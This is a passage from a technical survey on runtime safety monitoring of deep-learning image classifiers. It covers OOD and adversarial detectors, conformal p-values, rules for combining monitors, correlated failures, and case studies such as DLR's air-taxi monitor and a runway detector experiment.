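Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, use several layers without needing examples of anomalies. At each layer, their monitor finds the k normal images whose internal values are closest to those of the new image, and counts how many belong to each class. It then compares these counts kᵢ with the proportions πᵢ that are usual for images with the same predicted class:

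T = Σᵢ kᵢ log(kᵢ / (kπᵢ))

Suppose an image that the network labels "dog" normally has nine dogs and one cat among its ten neighbours. An image with this same mix has a T of 0, while one with two dogs and eight cats has a T of 13.6. The monitor turns each layer's T into a p-value, the share of normal images with a T at least as high, and combines the p-values into one number that measures how well the image fits the predicted class.

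The monitor's final score depends on the kind of anomaly. For OOD images, it measures only how poorly the image fits the predicted class. For attacks, the monitor divides the best fit with any other class by the fit with the predicted class, because an altered picture of a cat should still resemble a cat at some layers. Someone therefore has to choose a formula before knowing what kind of anomaly will arrive, or run both. Raghuram and colleagues expect an ordinary misclassified image to get only a medium score from the attack formula, because it fits both classes fairly well.

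In tests on three small-image datasets, Raghuram and colleagues' detector outperformed five others in almost all comparisons on adversarial images. The comparisons included an adaptive attack that tried to change the classes of an image's neighbours, although the attacker had only partial knowledge of the detector. On OOD images, their detector beat two others that also used only normal data. The Mahalanobis detector did better, but it had learned from examples of other OOD classes.

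*Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) also tested a single score, MACS, on ordinary misclassifications. MACS compresses the network's internal values at up to 25 layers and matches them to clusters found in the training data. The classes in each cluster give a rough class prediction for every layer. MACS arranges these predictions in a table and compares it with the average table for confident, correct answers of the same class. Low similarity means the network reached its answer in an unusual way.

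The next table shows results for a vision transformer, a common type of image network, that recognises the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Each monitor uses one threshold for all inputs, set to accept 95% of the images that the network classifies correctly. The table gives the percentage of problem inputs that each monitor also accepts, so lower is better.

| Input | Largest softmax probability | MACS | Feature squeezing |
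|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified CIFAR-100 images | 57% | 55% | 75% |
| Images with the strongest blur, noise and other corruptions | 65% | 57% | 73% |
| House numbers | 34% | 34% | 20% |
| Photographs of places | 49% | 40% | 51% |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 30% | 30% | 16% |
| PGD attack | 71% | 53% | 48% |

MACS had the most even results, but it still accepted more than half of the misclassified images. Softmax had a higher AUROC for misclassifications, at 0.90 against 0.87. MACS helped most against PGD attacks, which push the network towards confident wrong answers. Its AUROC on these was 0.87, while softmax had 0.55, barely better than chance. MACS nearly doubled the processing time per image on this network, whereas feature squeezing added about 180 times the network's own running time. Capelli and colleagues tested only standard attacks, so these results don't show how MACS would perform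 against an attacker who knew about it.

Capelli and colleagues also confirmed that the Mahalanobis detector depends heavily on its training examples. Its AUROC on photographs of places was 0.99 when they fitted the layer weights to such photographs, but 0.03 when they fitted them to images of house numbers. In the second case, the detector almost always rated a photograph of a place as more normal than a CIFAR-100 image.

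More recent evidence for a learned failure score is weak. Arunan (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, trained a small network to predict a CIFAR-10 classifier's errors from frequency patterns and other statistics of its internal activations. The average AUROC was 0.79, but the three training runs scored 0.91, 0.50 and 0.96, so one run was no better than guessing. The comparison with the largest softmax probability is also questionable, because that baseline scored only 0.505, far below its usual results on misclassifications.

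### How unevenly detectors cover anomalies

*Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) introduces BROAD, a benchmark that tests whether detectors work on more than one kind of anomaly. It is built from twelve datasets, with ImageNet as the normal data. The anomalies are new classes, adversarial images, computer-generated images, corruptions such as snow and blur, and photographs that show objects from two or more known classes. Any single label for these photographs is incomplete, so a system that looks for dangerous objects might label a picture of a knife and a hat as "hat" and treat it as safe.

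The table gives the AUROC of four detectors with a vision transformer. ViM is a detector that uses both features and logits.

| Detector | New classes | Attacks | Generated images | Corruptions | Several objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| ViM | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
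| Mahalanobis distance, all layers | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.26 |

All four do well on new classes, which most OOD research uses for testing, but their results on other kinds of anomaly differ widely. The all-layer Mahalanobis distance was the best detector tested on attacks and corruptions. On pictures of several objects it did worse than chance, rating most of them as more normal than ordinary ImageNet images. Softmax did much better on those pictures, so using the two together could catch more of what the Mahalanobis distance misses.

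The ranking of detectors also depends on the network. Averaged over all five kinds of anomaly, the last-layer Mahalanobis distance was the best single detector with the transformer and the third worst with ResNet-50.

### A common scale for different monitors

An energy of −7 and a Mahalanobis distance of 30 are not comparable, so engineers need to put them on a common scale before they can combine them. The conformal p-value does this by ranking a new score among the scores of n normal images in a calibration set:

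p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as extreme) / (n + 1)

If 39 of 999 calibration images have an energy at least as high as the new image's, p is 40/1,000, or 0.04. When the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%, whatever the monitor measures. The p-value is not the probability that the image is normal, because that probability also depends on how common anomalies are.

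The size of the calibration set limits how small a p-value can be. With 99 images, the smallest possible value is 0.01, so a monitor with a 0.1% false-alarm limit could never raise an alarm. As with prediction sets, the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 99 images and a limit of 5%, the long-run false-alarm rate of a single monitor will usually lie between 2% and 9%. With 999 images, the range is about 4% to 6%.

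### Rules for combining the p-values

The simplest way to combine monitors is an OR rule, which rejects an output if any monitor raises an alarm, as in the runway experiment. If three independent monitors each have a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chance that at least one of them flags a normal image is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3%

With ten monitors, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 40%. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance at or below 5% by dividing the 0.05 threshold by the number of monitors. With three monitors, at least one must produce a p-value of 0.0167 or less to raise an alarm. Equivalently, the system can multiply the smallest p-value by three and compare the result with 0.05.

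Fisher's method combines all of the p-values, so several moderately suspicious scores can add up to an alarm. It calculates

F = −2 Σⱼ log pⱼ

and compares F with a chi-squared distribution that has two degrees of freedom per monitor. Suppose three monitors give p-values of 0.04, 0.10 and 0.09. Their product is 0.00036, F is 15.9, and the combined p-value is 0.015, which triggers an alarm at the 5% level. Bonferroni gives 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 and no alarm. The OR rule also raises an alarm, because 0.04 is below 0.05, but it would do the same if the other two monitors had found nothing unusual.

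Fisher's method is weaker when only one monitor gives a low p-value. For p-values of 0.01, 0.80 and 0.90, it gives a combined p-value of 0.13 and no alarm, while Bonferroni gives 0.03 and raises one. This case may be common if each monitor specialises in a different threat. For example, a small adversarial perturbation could produce an extreme score in one detector and leave brightness and entropy unchanged.

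A learned combiner uses data to determine how to combine the scores. The logistic regression in the Mahalanobis detector is one, but it needs examples of anomalies. Guille-Escuret and colleagues avoid this need by fitting a mixture of ten Gaussian distributions to the scores of normal images that the network classified correctly. A new image is suspicious if its combination of scores has a low probability under this mixture. The method can detect an unusual combination even when each score looks ordinary. For instance, if the scores from two monitors nearly always rise and fall together, an image with one fairly high and one fairly low score would stand out.

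With the vision transformer, a mixture of eight detectors reached an average AUROC of 0.844 on BROAD, compared with 0.776 for the best single detector. The mixture rarely beat the best detector for each kind of anomaly, but none of its results was as poor as 0.26. With ResNet-50, the paper's results show a smaller gain of 1.94 percentage points, from 71.93% for the best single detector to 73.87% for the mixture. The paper's text gives the gain as 4.04 points, which matches the mixture's lead over another detector, ReAct.

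Running many detectors can be slow. One of the full combinations took up to 14 times as long as an ordinary pass through the network. A version that used only five scores, all taken from values the network already computes, added 19% to 25% to the time of an ordinary pass. It kept most of the benefit, with an average AUROC of 0.827 on the transformer. This version seems more practical for a camera system that has to process many frames a second.

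### Correlated monitors

Fisher's method assumes that the monitors' p-values are independent on normal images, but they rarely are when the monitors use the same features or logits. A harmless reflection that raises the energy score may also raise the nearest-neighbour distance, and Fisher's method then counts the same evidence twice.

The effect is easiest to calculate for three monitors that always give the same p-value. At the 5% level, F has to exceed 12.6, which happens whenever the shared p-value is below 0.123.

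| Rule, with an intended limit of 5% | False alarms, independent monitors | False alarms, identical monitors |
|---|---|---|
| OR, with 5% for each monitor | 14.3% | 5% |
| Bonferroni | 4.9% | 1.7% |
| Fisher | 5% | 12.3% |

The relative error grows as the false-alarm limit gets stricter. With a target rate of 0.1%, Fisher's method would produce a false-alarm rate of 2.4% for three identical monitors, 24 times the target. Bonferroni stays within its limit however the monitors are correlated, but it misses more anomalies when they overlap because it corrects for tests that add little new information.

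Raghuram and colleagues acknowledge the independence problem and also test combining the layers' p-values with the harmonic mean, which tolerates correlation better. For 0.04, 0.10 and 0.09, the harmonic mean is about 0.065, so it would not raise an alarm at the 5% level. A more general solution is to treat F as an ordinary score, compute it for a second set of normal images, and rank the new image's F among those values. The reference values then include the same correlation, so the false-alarm rate is right even if the monitors are identical. Raghuram and colleagues also set their final threshold from scores on normal images, so the false assumption of independence mainly affects how well their combined score separates anomalies from normal images.

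Correlation also arises when an operator combines one monitor's p-values over many images. If the calibration set happens to contain few high scores, every new image will tend to get a p-value that is too low. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows that this makes Fisher's method unreliable for deciding whether a batch contains any outliers. If the batch and the calibration set contain 100 images each, Fisher's usual threshold of 234 is meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate, but the actual rate would be about 12%.

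*Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) gives a corrected threshold, which it credits to Bates and colleagues. For b images in the batch, m calibration images and a usual threshold t, the new threshold is

t√(1 + b/m) − 2b(√(1 + b/m) − 1)

In the example, this raises the threshold from 234 to 248. The correction is exact only in the limit of large sets and is negligible when the calibration set is much larger than the batch.

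The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, remains valid when many separate images share a calibration set. But *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) points out that the proof requires the underlying test statistics to be independent. The proof therefore does not automatically cover several correlated monitors that score the same image.

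### Calibration under shift and attack

A harmless shift breaks the exchangeability that conformal p-values need, just as it does for prediction sets, and it can affect every monitor at once. Suppose a new camera raises three independent, bell-shaped scores by one standard deviation without harming the model's accuracy. A monitor with a 5% limit would then flag 26% of normal images, and the three together would flag 59% under the OR rule. Bonferroni would still flag 34%, because it corrects for the number of monitors and cannot compensate for an outdated calibration set.

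A shift can also change how the monitors' scores relate to one another. Two scores that are nearly independent in clear weather may both rise in fog, so a combiner fitted to clear images will misjudge how unusual it is for both to be high. If the system is meant to handle foggy approaches, engineers need foggy images in the calibration set and preferably a separate threshold for fog.

An attacker who chooses inputs based on their scores also breaks exchangeability, which leads to missed alarms. A combined p-value of 0.60 is therefore not evidence that the image is unaltered.

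### What a combined score hides

With a single score, engineers maintain only one threshold and one calibration procedure, and they don't need to know how several monitors are correlated. A score such as MACS can also respond to more than one kind of problem without training on examples of each. If every alarm leads to the same response, such as ignoring one camera frame, the system may not need to identify the cause.

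The classification by Dario and colleagues suggests a drawback of relying on one score from internal features, such as the Mahalanobis distance. The score cannot show whether the problem lies in the image or the model.

Combining separate monitors into one number can hide the same information. Suppose one monitor checks an image's brightness and edges, and another checks the network's features. A p-value of 0.60 from the first and 0.001 from the second would suggest that the image looks ordinary but the network has processed it strangely, perhaps because of an attack or a weakness in the model. The reverse would suggest an unusual image that the network has processed normally. Fisher's method combines either pair into the same p-value, 0.005.

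Averaging can also hide a warning. Valentin and colleagues propose a monitor that checks directly for the features the network needs to locate the runway, because the network can answer confidently without them even when the image looks normal. If the system averaged this monitor's result with reassuring scores for the input and output, it might accept such an answer.

The system can use a combined score to accept or reject the output, and keep the separate scores for later investigation. But if different causes call for different responses within seconds, the system has to use the separate scores in the decision itself.

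### Whether more monitors raise an attacker's cost

Combining several detectors may not make a system much harder to evade. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested this against an attacker who knew the model and all of its defences. They used small changes to the images to defeat feature squeezing, an ensemble of specialised classifiers, and a combination of three detectors that other researchers had developed independently.

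To compare how difficult the attacks were, He and colleagues measured how much an attacker had to change an image, using the L2 distance with pixel values between 0 and 1. The table shows the average change needed to fool a CIFAR-10 classifier protected by each component of feature squeezing.

| Defence | Average change needed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.214 |
| Smoothing with a median filter | 0.205 |
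| Fewer colour levels | 0.945 |

The attack succeeded on every image in these tests. Reducing the colour levels forced the attacker to change the image more than four times as much, but the change was still too small to see. Smoothing did not help. The detector that combined the two methods was not much stronger than colour reduction alone. Evading the three independent detectors together took only slightly more distortion than evading the strongest one.

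He and colleagues suggest that this happens because an attack that evades one defence often evades others too. An attacker who knows all the monitors can search for one change that fools the classifier and keeps every score below its threshold. If the monitors miss similar inputs, adding another lengthens the search but may barely increase the size of the change needed. A combination would offer much better protection only if changes that evade one monitor tended to trigger another.

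*ATHENA* (2020) proposes much larger and more varied ensembles for this reason. It trains many classifiers, each on a differently transformed version of the data, and combines their answers, for example by majority vote. It argues that two or three transformations are unlikely to work against every attack, whereas a larger set can make up for the weaknesses of its members. This is a reasonable reply to He and colleagues, who tested only small ensembles. But greater variety helps against an informed attacker only if it removes weaknesses the classifiers share, and good results on a range of standard attacks cannot establish that.

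Guille-Escuret and colleagues argue more modestly that a detector may stop ready-made attacks that transfer from other models, and force the attacker to design one for that particular system. Using several monitors could strengthen this effect, because a monitor that catches one standard attack can miss another. In tests by Capelli and colleagues, softmax scores detected many Carlini–Wagner attacks, which produce low-confidence predictions, but few PGD attacks, which produce high-confidence ones.

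The extra effort needed to defeat several monitors therefore depends on what the attacker knows. Someone who reuses a public attack may fail against the second or third monitor, while someone with full access to the system may only need more computing time. Tramèr's proof that detection is nearly as hard as robust classification also applies to a combination of detectors, provided the combination judges one image at a time. A claim that several weak detectors together stop nearly all adaptive attacks needs as much scrutiny as a claim about one detector.

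Adding monitors can make one kind of attack easier. Under an OR rule, an attacker who wants to disable the system with false alarms only has to trigger the most sensitive monitor, and each added monitor is another possible target. A Bonferroni correction makes each threshold stricter, but it limits false alarms only on normal images, not on inputs designed to cause them.

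## Arranging the monitors around the model

A rule for combining scores can only use the scores available at decision time. Which scores are available depends on where engineers place the monitors, what order the monitors run in, and how often they report.

### What each position can detect

Engineers can monitor the model's input, internal layers and output, as well as the behaviour of the whole system. The table mostly follows the survey by Ferreira and colleagues.

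| Position | Detects best | Tends to miss | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Sensor faults, weather, lighting | Errors peculiar to one model | Low for simple image statistics |
| Internal layers | Unusual processing of an input | Varies with the layer engineers choose | High if the monitor uses many layers |
| Output | Low confidence, implausible answers | Confident and plausible errors | Low, unless the method runs the model repeatedly |
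| Whole system | Conflicts with other sensors or with the vehicle's motion | Errors about what an object means | Depends on the extra sensors |

An input monitor works without the model, so a separate team can build and test it. Some input monitors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unfamiliar, even if its brightness and contrast are normal. But two networks can learn different features from the same training data, so the autoencoder may reconstruct an image well even when the model misreads it.

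Output monitors are more useful when they compare several frames. If the box marking a runway appears, disappears and reappears within a fraction of a second, at least one of those outputs is probably wrong. Ferreira and colleagues describe a whole-system monitor that compares the regions a camera model has outlined with distances from a laser scanner. The scanner can help check shape and position, but not what a traffic sign means.

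One monitor can also cover several positions. *TERMon* (2026), a design for small embedded devices, summarises each run of a model in eight numbers. Two describe the input, three the internal activations, and three the output. The output numbers are the largest softmax probability, its margin over the second largest, and the entropy. The device computes all eight as the data pass through the model, without storing whole layers or running the model again.

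Systems with several inputs or several models need monitors in more places. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) recommends listing every data path, including results one model passes to another, and monitoring those where a likely fault would violate a requirement. In the runway example, satellite navigation is such a path, because a false position could make the ODD monitor accept an image from outside the landing cone.

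### Serial chains and parallel monitors

In a serial chain, each monitor runs only if the previous one has accepted the input. Dario and colleagues put the ODD check first because they treat in-distribution images as a subset of those inside the ODD. In a parallel layout, all monitors process the input and send their results to one decision unit.

Suppose the input checks take 5 milliseconds, the model takes 20 and a check of its internal values takes 3. A serial chain takes 28 milliseconds to accept an image but only 5 to reject one at the input. If the input checks run alongside the model, every decision takes 23 milliseconds. The serial chain saves computing power because the model never processes images that the input checks reject. The parallel layout saves 5 milliseconds on each accepted image, and would save 15 if the input checks took 15.

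The serial chain also loses information. If each stage passes on only "accept" or "reject", the system cannot use Fisher's method to combine moderately suspicious scores. When an early stage rejects an image, the later monitors produce no scores, so investigators have less evidence about the cause. Engineers also cannot measure how often the model would have been right about the images rejected early.

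A chain can avoid much of this loss if each stage passes its score forward and the system runs the model on a small sample of rejected images, recording the outputs without acting on them. Engineers should calibrate each later monitor on images that the earlier stages have accepted, because those are the only images it will receive in service.

### Present, near past and near future

Monitors also differ in the time period they cover. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) proposes running three kinds of monitor together. A present-time monitor tests the current input or output, a near-past monitor checks a recent window for patterns, and a near-future monitor extrapolates the current trend.

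Their reason is that well-designed systems can usually tolerate one wrong answer but may not tolerate a persistent failure. A model with 99% accuracy that processes 30 frames a second makes an error about once every three seconds. If errors were independent, five wrong frames in a row would occur about once in ten years of continuous operation. But consecutive frames resemble each other, so a patch of fog could easily cause five errors in a row on a single approach.

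Kaakai and Raffi illustrate the three checks with a model whose output should follow a straight line and stay between an upper and a lower limit. When the output crosses a limit, the present-time monitor raises an alarm. Later the output starts to oscillate. Only the near-past monitor can identify this, and it needs several readings. Finally the output turns sharply towards a limit, and the near-future monitor raises an alarm before the output reaches it.

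Suppose a model's estimate of a landing aircraft's sideways offset must stay below 10 metres, and the last four estimates, one second apart, were 2, 4, 6 and 8 metres. A straight-line forecast gives one second's warning before the estimate reaches the limit. However, the aircraft may really be drifting, in which case the model is right and the pilot needs its estimate. The monitor would have to compare the trend with motion sensor readings to tell real drift from a model error.

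Kaakai and Raffi reported results only for present-time checks because the other two parts were still in development. The checks monitored a model that inspects welds in car axles. In an independent evaluation on 11,000 images, they caught between 90% and 100% of images with medium or strong blur or abnormal brightness, depending on the type of defect. Between 68% and 79% of alarms were correct. The evaluation measured image quality and did not test whether the model had misjudged the weld.

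### What each monitor should report

A decision unit that receives only "alarm" or "no alarm" can do little more than apply an OR rule. A more useful message would contain six items, shown here for a runway image taken in fog.

| Item | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Edge value of 0.02 | Engineers can reanalyse it later |
| Calibrated level | p-value of 0.003 | The unit can compare it with other monitors |
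| Suspected cause | Fog or defocused lens | Different causes may need different responses |
| Time stamp | When the camera took the image | The unit can match the verdict to the right output |
| Monitor's own health | Running, all inputs present | A crashed monitor raises no alarms |
| Model version | The detector version used for calibration | The unit can reject an outdated monitor |

The time stamp matters because monitors run at different speeds. A result from a monitor that reports once a second may be a second old, and a camera running at 30 frames a second will have taken 30 more images in that time. The health report needs a time limit too, so that the unit doesn't keep relying on the last "normal" message from a monitor that has stopped.

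Not every monitor can fill in all six items. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) connects two monitors to a software agent that sends reports. One tracks the order of events, such as whether a valid approval came before the request. The other checks each report's destination and text, and blocks the report if it contains a certain marker for a secret key. With only the text monitor running, the agent carried out two of six unsafe requests, because that monitor cannot detect a missing or expired approval. The two monitors worked together without sharing inputs or a vocabulary for their verdicts. Fixed rules like these have no natural p-value, so a message format should allow that item to be empty instead of requiring a made-up number.

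### DLR's air-taxi monitor

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a parallel design from DLR, the German Aerospace Center, for an air taxi that must not land if anyone is standing on the landing site. An object detector processes up to 15 frames a second from a downward-facing camera to detect people.

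The ODD monitor contains four checks that use the aircraft's navigation sensors:

- Height above ground must be between 20 and 50 metres. The software subtracts the terrain height on a stored map from the satellite altitude.
- Speed must not exceed 10 metres per second, since faster flight can blur the image.
- The camera must point within 10 degrees of straight down.
- The aircraft must stay inside virtual boundaries around the test area, where the background resembles the training images.

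A further check follows the planned route and reports if the aircraft leaves it or takes too long to reach the next waypoint.

The OOD monitor measures the same four image properties that Dario and colleagues later used for runways. It applies fixed limits to exclude very poor images and a second set of limits based on the training data. Unlike the runway monitor, it also computes a Mahalanobis distance across all four properties to catch unusual combinations. A safety switch marks the detector's output as trustworthy only if both monitors accept. In the tests, the system sent the annotated video to an operator on the ground, while a separate controller flew the aircraft.

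The team made twelve flights with a six-rotor drone in October 2022, using mannequins as people, and labelled a random sample of 587 of the 6,993 images recorded. Across all flights, 74% of the detector's boxes were correct and it found 51% of the labelled figures. On images inside the ODD limits, these shares rose to 96% and 87%. The limits clearly exclude conditions in which this detector works badly. But the team deliberately broke them on six of the twelve flights, so the improvement would be smaller for an aircraft that rarely leaves its ODD.

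For the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge value stayed at or below 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 on the comparison flights. Any threshold between these values would have separated the images perfectly, although a slightly dirty lens would be harder to detect.

The detector still missed 13% of the figures inside the ODD. Misses are the dangerous kind of error for a landing, and the system has no monitor on the detector's internal layers or output that could catch them.

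### SYSAI and R2U2 on a centreline tracker

He, Schumann and Yu (2022), a team from NASA and Boeing, put more emphasis on behaviour over time. In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, they monitor a neural network used to steer a taxiing aircraft along the runway centreline. The network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a simple controller turns these estimates into steering commands. They ran all tests in a flight simulator.

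The design has two parts. One is SYSAI, a statistical analysis tool that engineers use before deployment. It runs the simulator repeatedly, builds a model of when the aircraft stays within a chosen distance of the centreline, and picks new test cases near the boundary between success and failure. Almost no runs stayed within 30 feet, about half stayed within 40 feet, and all stayed within 50 feet. With the 40-foot limit, the success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Earlier images were darker than the training images, and later ones showed the aircraft's own shadow.

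Engineers use these results to write rules for R2U2, which checks the system once or ten times a second during operation. Some rules apply at every moment, such as that taxiing speed must stay between 0 and 5 metres per second. Others use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. One raises an alarm if a heading error above 10 degrees does not fall to 8 degrees within about ten seconds. Another allows an extreme output that lasts less than two seconds, and engineers can limit how many such outputs may occur in 20 seconds. R2U2 can also analyse a signal's frequencies to find oscillations in the steering.

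The monitor for a blocked camera combines the two parts. SYSAI places a black square at different positions in the image and maps where it makes the tracker fail. The risky areas are near the horizon and the front wheel. In service, a conventional algorithm finds blocked parts of the image, and R2U2 compares them with the map and adds up the risk. Temporal rules then remove brief signals and prevent darkness from triggering the alarm. If the problem persists, a switch can replace the network's output with that of a fallback component. Using the map avoids shutting down the network over dirt in a harmless corner of the image.

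Neither system includes all three detection functions.

| Function | DLR monitor | SYSAI and R2U2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | No | No; R2U2 supports probabilistic reasoning, but the team did not use it |
| Distribution shift detection | Yes, from four image properties | Partly, through checks on brightness, contrast and blockage |
| Adversarial detection | No | No |

Some attacks might still trigger an alarm, for instance if a printed patch made the steering oscillate, but neither team tested this. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues sketch a heart-diagnosis system that has both OOD and adversarial detectors and sends rejected cases to a doctor, but they did not test it either.

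### Failures that the model and monitor share

A monitor is of little use if it fails on the same inputs as the model. Suppose the model is wrong on 1% of images and the monitor misses 10% of problems in general. If the two fail independently, 0.1% of images produce an undetected error. If the monitor misses half of the images that the model gets wrong, the figure is 0.5%. When a single cause, such as a frozen camera, makes both components fail, engineers call it a common-cause failure. In a cascading failure, a fault in one component disables the other, for example when the model uses all the memory that the monitor needs.

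Two components built separately can still fail on the same inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson that compared programs different people had written from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts. A later study of code from twelve language models found the same pattern, and a majority vote among five programs achieved less than half of the reliability gain that independent failures would have given. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) found correlated errors among machine learning models too, particularly when the models shared algorithms, training data or a foundation model.

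A monitor can share features, training data, sensors and hardware with the model it checks. A Mahalanobis monitor uses the model's own features, so if the network gives a truck the same features as an empty runway, the monitor will accept the image. An autoencoder trained on the same images as the model has the same gaps in its data. In the DLR system, the OOD monitor uses the same camera as the detector. The team also ran the model and monitors without the independent hardware that they acknowledge certification would require. The altitude and speed checks are better protected because they use satellite navigation, which tape on the camera lens does not affect.

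According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), the functional safety standard IEC 61508 requires sufficient independence between a machine learning component and its monitor. Engineers have to analyse common-cause and cascading failures and remove their causes. An attacker who can alter the monitor's data creates a further dependence. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves for a class of control systems that an attacker who influences enough measurements can make a safe and an unsafe situation look identical. The monitor in such a system therefore needs some measurements the attacker cannot reach.

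A completely independent monitor, with no access to the model, cannot detect errors peculiar to that model, which may be most of its errors on ordinary images. It seems better to combine a monitor that uses the model's features with one that uses a different sensor, and to measure how often both miss the same error.

### When the model changes

A model update can make a monitor unreliable without any visible fault. A monitor of a model's features or logits fits only the model version used to calibrate it. Suppose a monitor rejects any image with an energy above −7, and an update raises every logit by 2. The softmax probabilities stay the same, so an accuracy test would show no change. But every energy falls by 2, so an image with an energy of −6, which the monitor used to reject, now has −8 and passes. A real update would not shift all logits equally, but their overall level can still change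 because the standard training loss does not fix it.

Retraining can also change what each feature represents, which invalidates the class averages and neighbours that feature monitors store. A large change would probably set off enough alarms for operators to notice, but a small one might only weaken detection. The centreline tracker's risk map also needs a new analysis after retraining, because the risky areas depend on how the network was trained.

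Input monitors don't depend on the model's weights, but they do depend on its training data. If engineers retrain a runway detector on foggy images and keep the old OOD monitor, it will still reject foggy images that the model can now handle. ODD limits need revision only if the intended operating conditions change, or if tests show that the new model no longer works throughout them. Ferreira and colleagues point out that when a developer trains the model and its rejection function together, as in some forms of selective classification, any change to the monitor means retraining the whole model.

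Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest using logged data to recalibrate the monitors at set intervals in systems that continue to learn in service. A fixed interval leaves a gap between each model change and the next recalibration. Where developers release distinct versions, it therefore seems safer to release the model, monitors and thresholds together and prevent the system from starting if their versions don't match. Before the release, engineers can test all three together on stored examples of past failures and on new adaptive attacks.

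Logged data can also bias the new thresholds. If a monitor rejects 5% of normal images and engineers recalibrate it using only the images it accepted, the new threshold rejects another 5% of those. The monitor then rejects 9.75% of normal images, and after five such recalibrations it rejects 26%. To prevent this, engineers need to keep the rejected images, have people check a sample, and include the normal ones in the next calibration set in their original proportion.

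## Measured gains and costs of combined monitoring

Each monitor that engineers add can catch more errors but also reject more correct answers. Engineers have to measure both effects on the same inputs to decide whether a combination is worth using.

### Three safety metrics

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three metrics for this. Safety gain (SG) is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard (RH) is the hazard that remains, and availability cost (AC) is the useful work that the system loses. The simplest version treats every image separately and every error as equally dangerous. For n test images, a model f, correct answers yᵢ and a monitor m that returns 1 to reject an output and 0 to accept it:

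SG = (number of images with f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ and m(xᵢ) = 1) / n

RH = (number of images with f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ and m(xᵢ) = 0) / n

AC = (number of images with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and m(xᵢ) = 1) / n

SG and RH add up to the model's error rate without a monitor. The three metrics also give the share of errors caught, SG / (SG + RH), and the error rate among accepted images, RH / (1 − SG − AC).

AUROC provides none of this information, because it averages over all thresholds and ignores how often the model is wrong. In tests of *TERMon*, the monitor for small devices, output entropy separated ordinary CIFAR-10 images from pictures of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.836. But at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, it detected only 2.8% of the house numbers.

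AUROC cannot be computed for some monitors because they have no single threshold. For this reason, Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024) excluded a box monitor from the AUROC comparison in *Monitizer*. The OMS monitor in the runway experiment is of the same type. The three safety metrics can be computed from the final decision to accept or reject alone, so they also apply to a layer that combines several accept-or-reject rules.

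The simple version does not distinguish minor errors from serious ones. Misreading a stop sign as a speed limit sign counts the same as misreading a speed limit of 30 as 20.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues used these metrics to test their ODD, OOD and OMS monitors, alone and in every combination. The runway detector was YOLOv5-n, a small version of a common object detector, trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. The main test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, each showing one runway. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a box that did not match the correct one. A match required the two boxes to overlap by at least 70% of the total area they covered, whereas many tests require only 50%.

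Without monitors, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's figures and do not appear in the paper itself.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images accepted | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 100% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 79.5% | 19.6% |
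| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 80.9% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 89.4% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 65.1% | 19.5% |
| ODD and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 72.3% | 17.6% |
| OOD and OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 72.7% | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 59.2% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together caught 48% of the errors. Dario and colleagues call them complementary because the combined safety gain is close to the sum of the individual gains. But the monitors also rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 41% of the errors and left the error rate among accepted images at 20.2%. The monitors lowered that rate only to 17.7%, a small improvement for so many rejected images.

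Most of the improvement came from the OMS monitor. It rejected 11% of the images and caught 20% of the errors, nearly twice as many as random rejection would. The ODD monitor rejected 21% of the images to catch 23% of the errors, and the OOD monitor rejected 19% to catch 20%. When added to the other two, the OOD monitor rejected another 13% of all images without lowering the error rate among those accepted.

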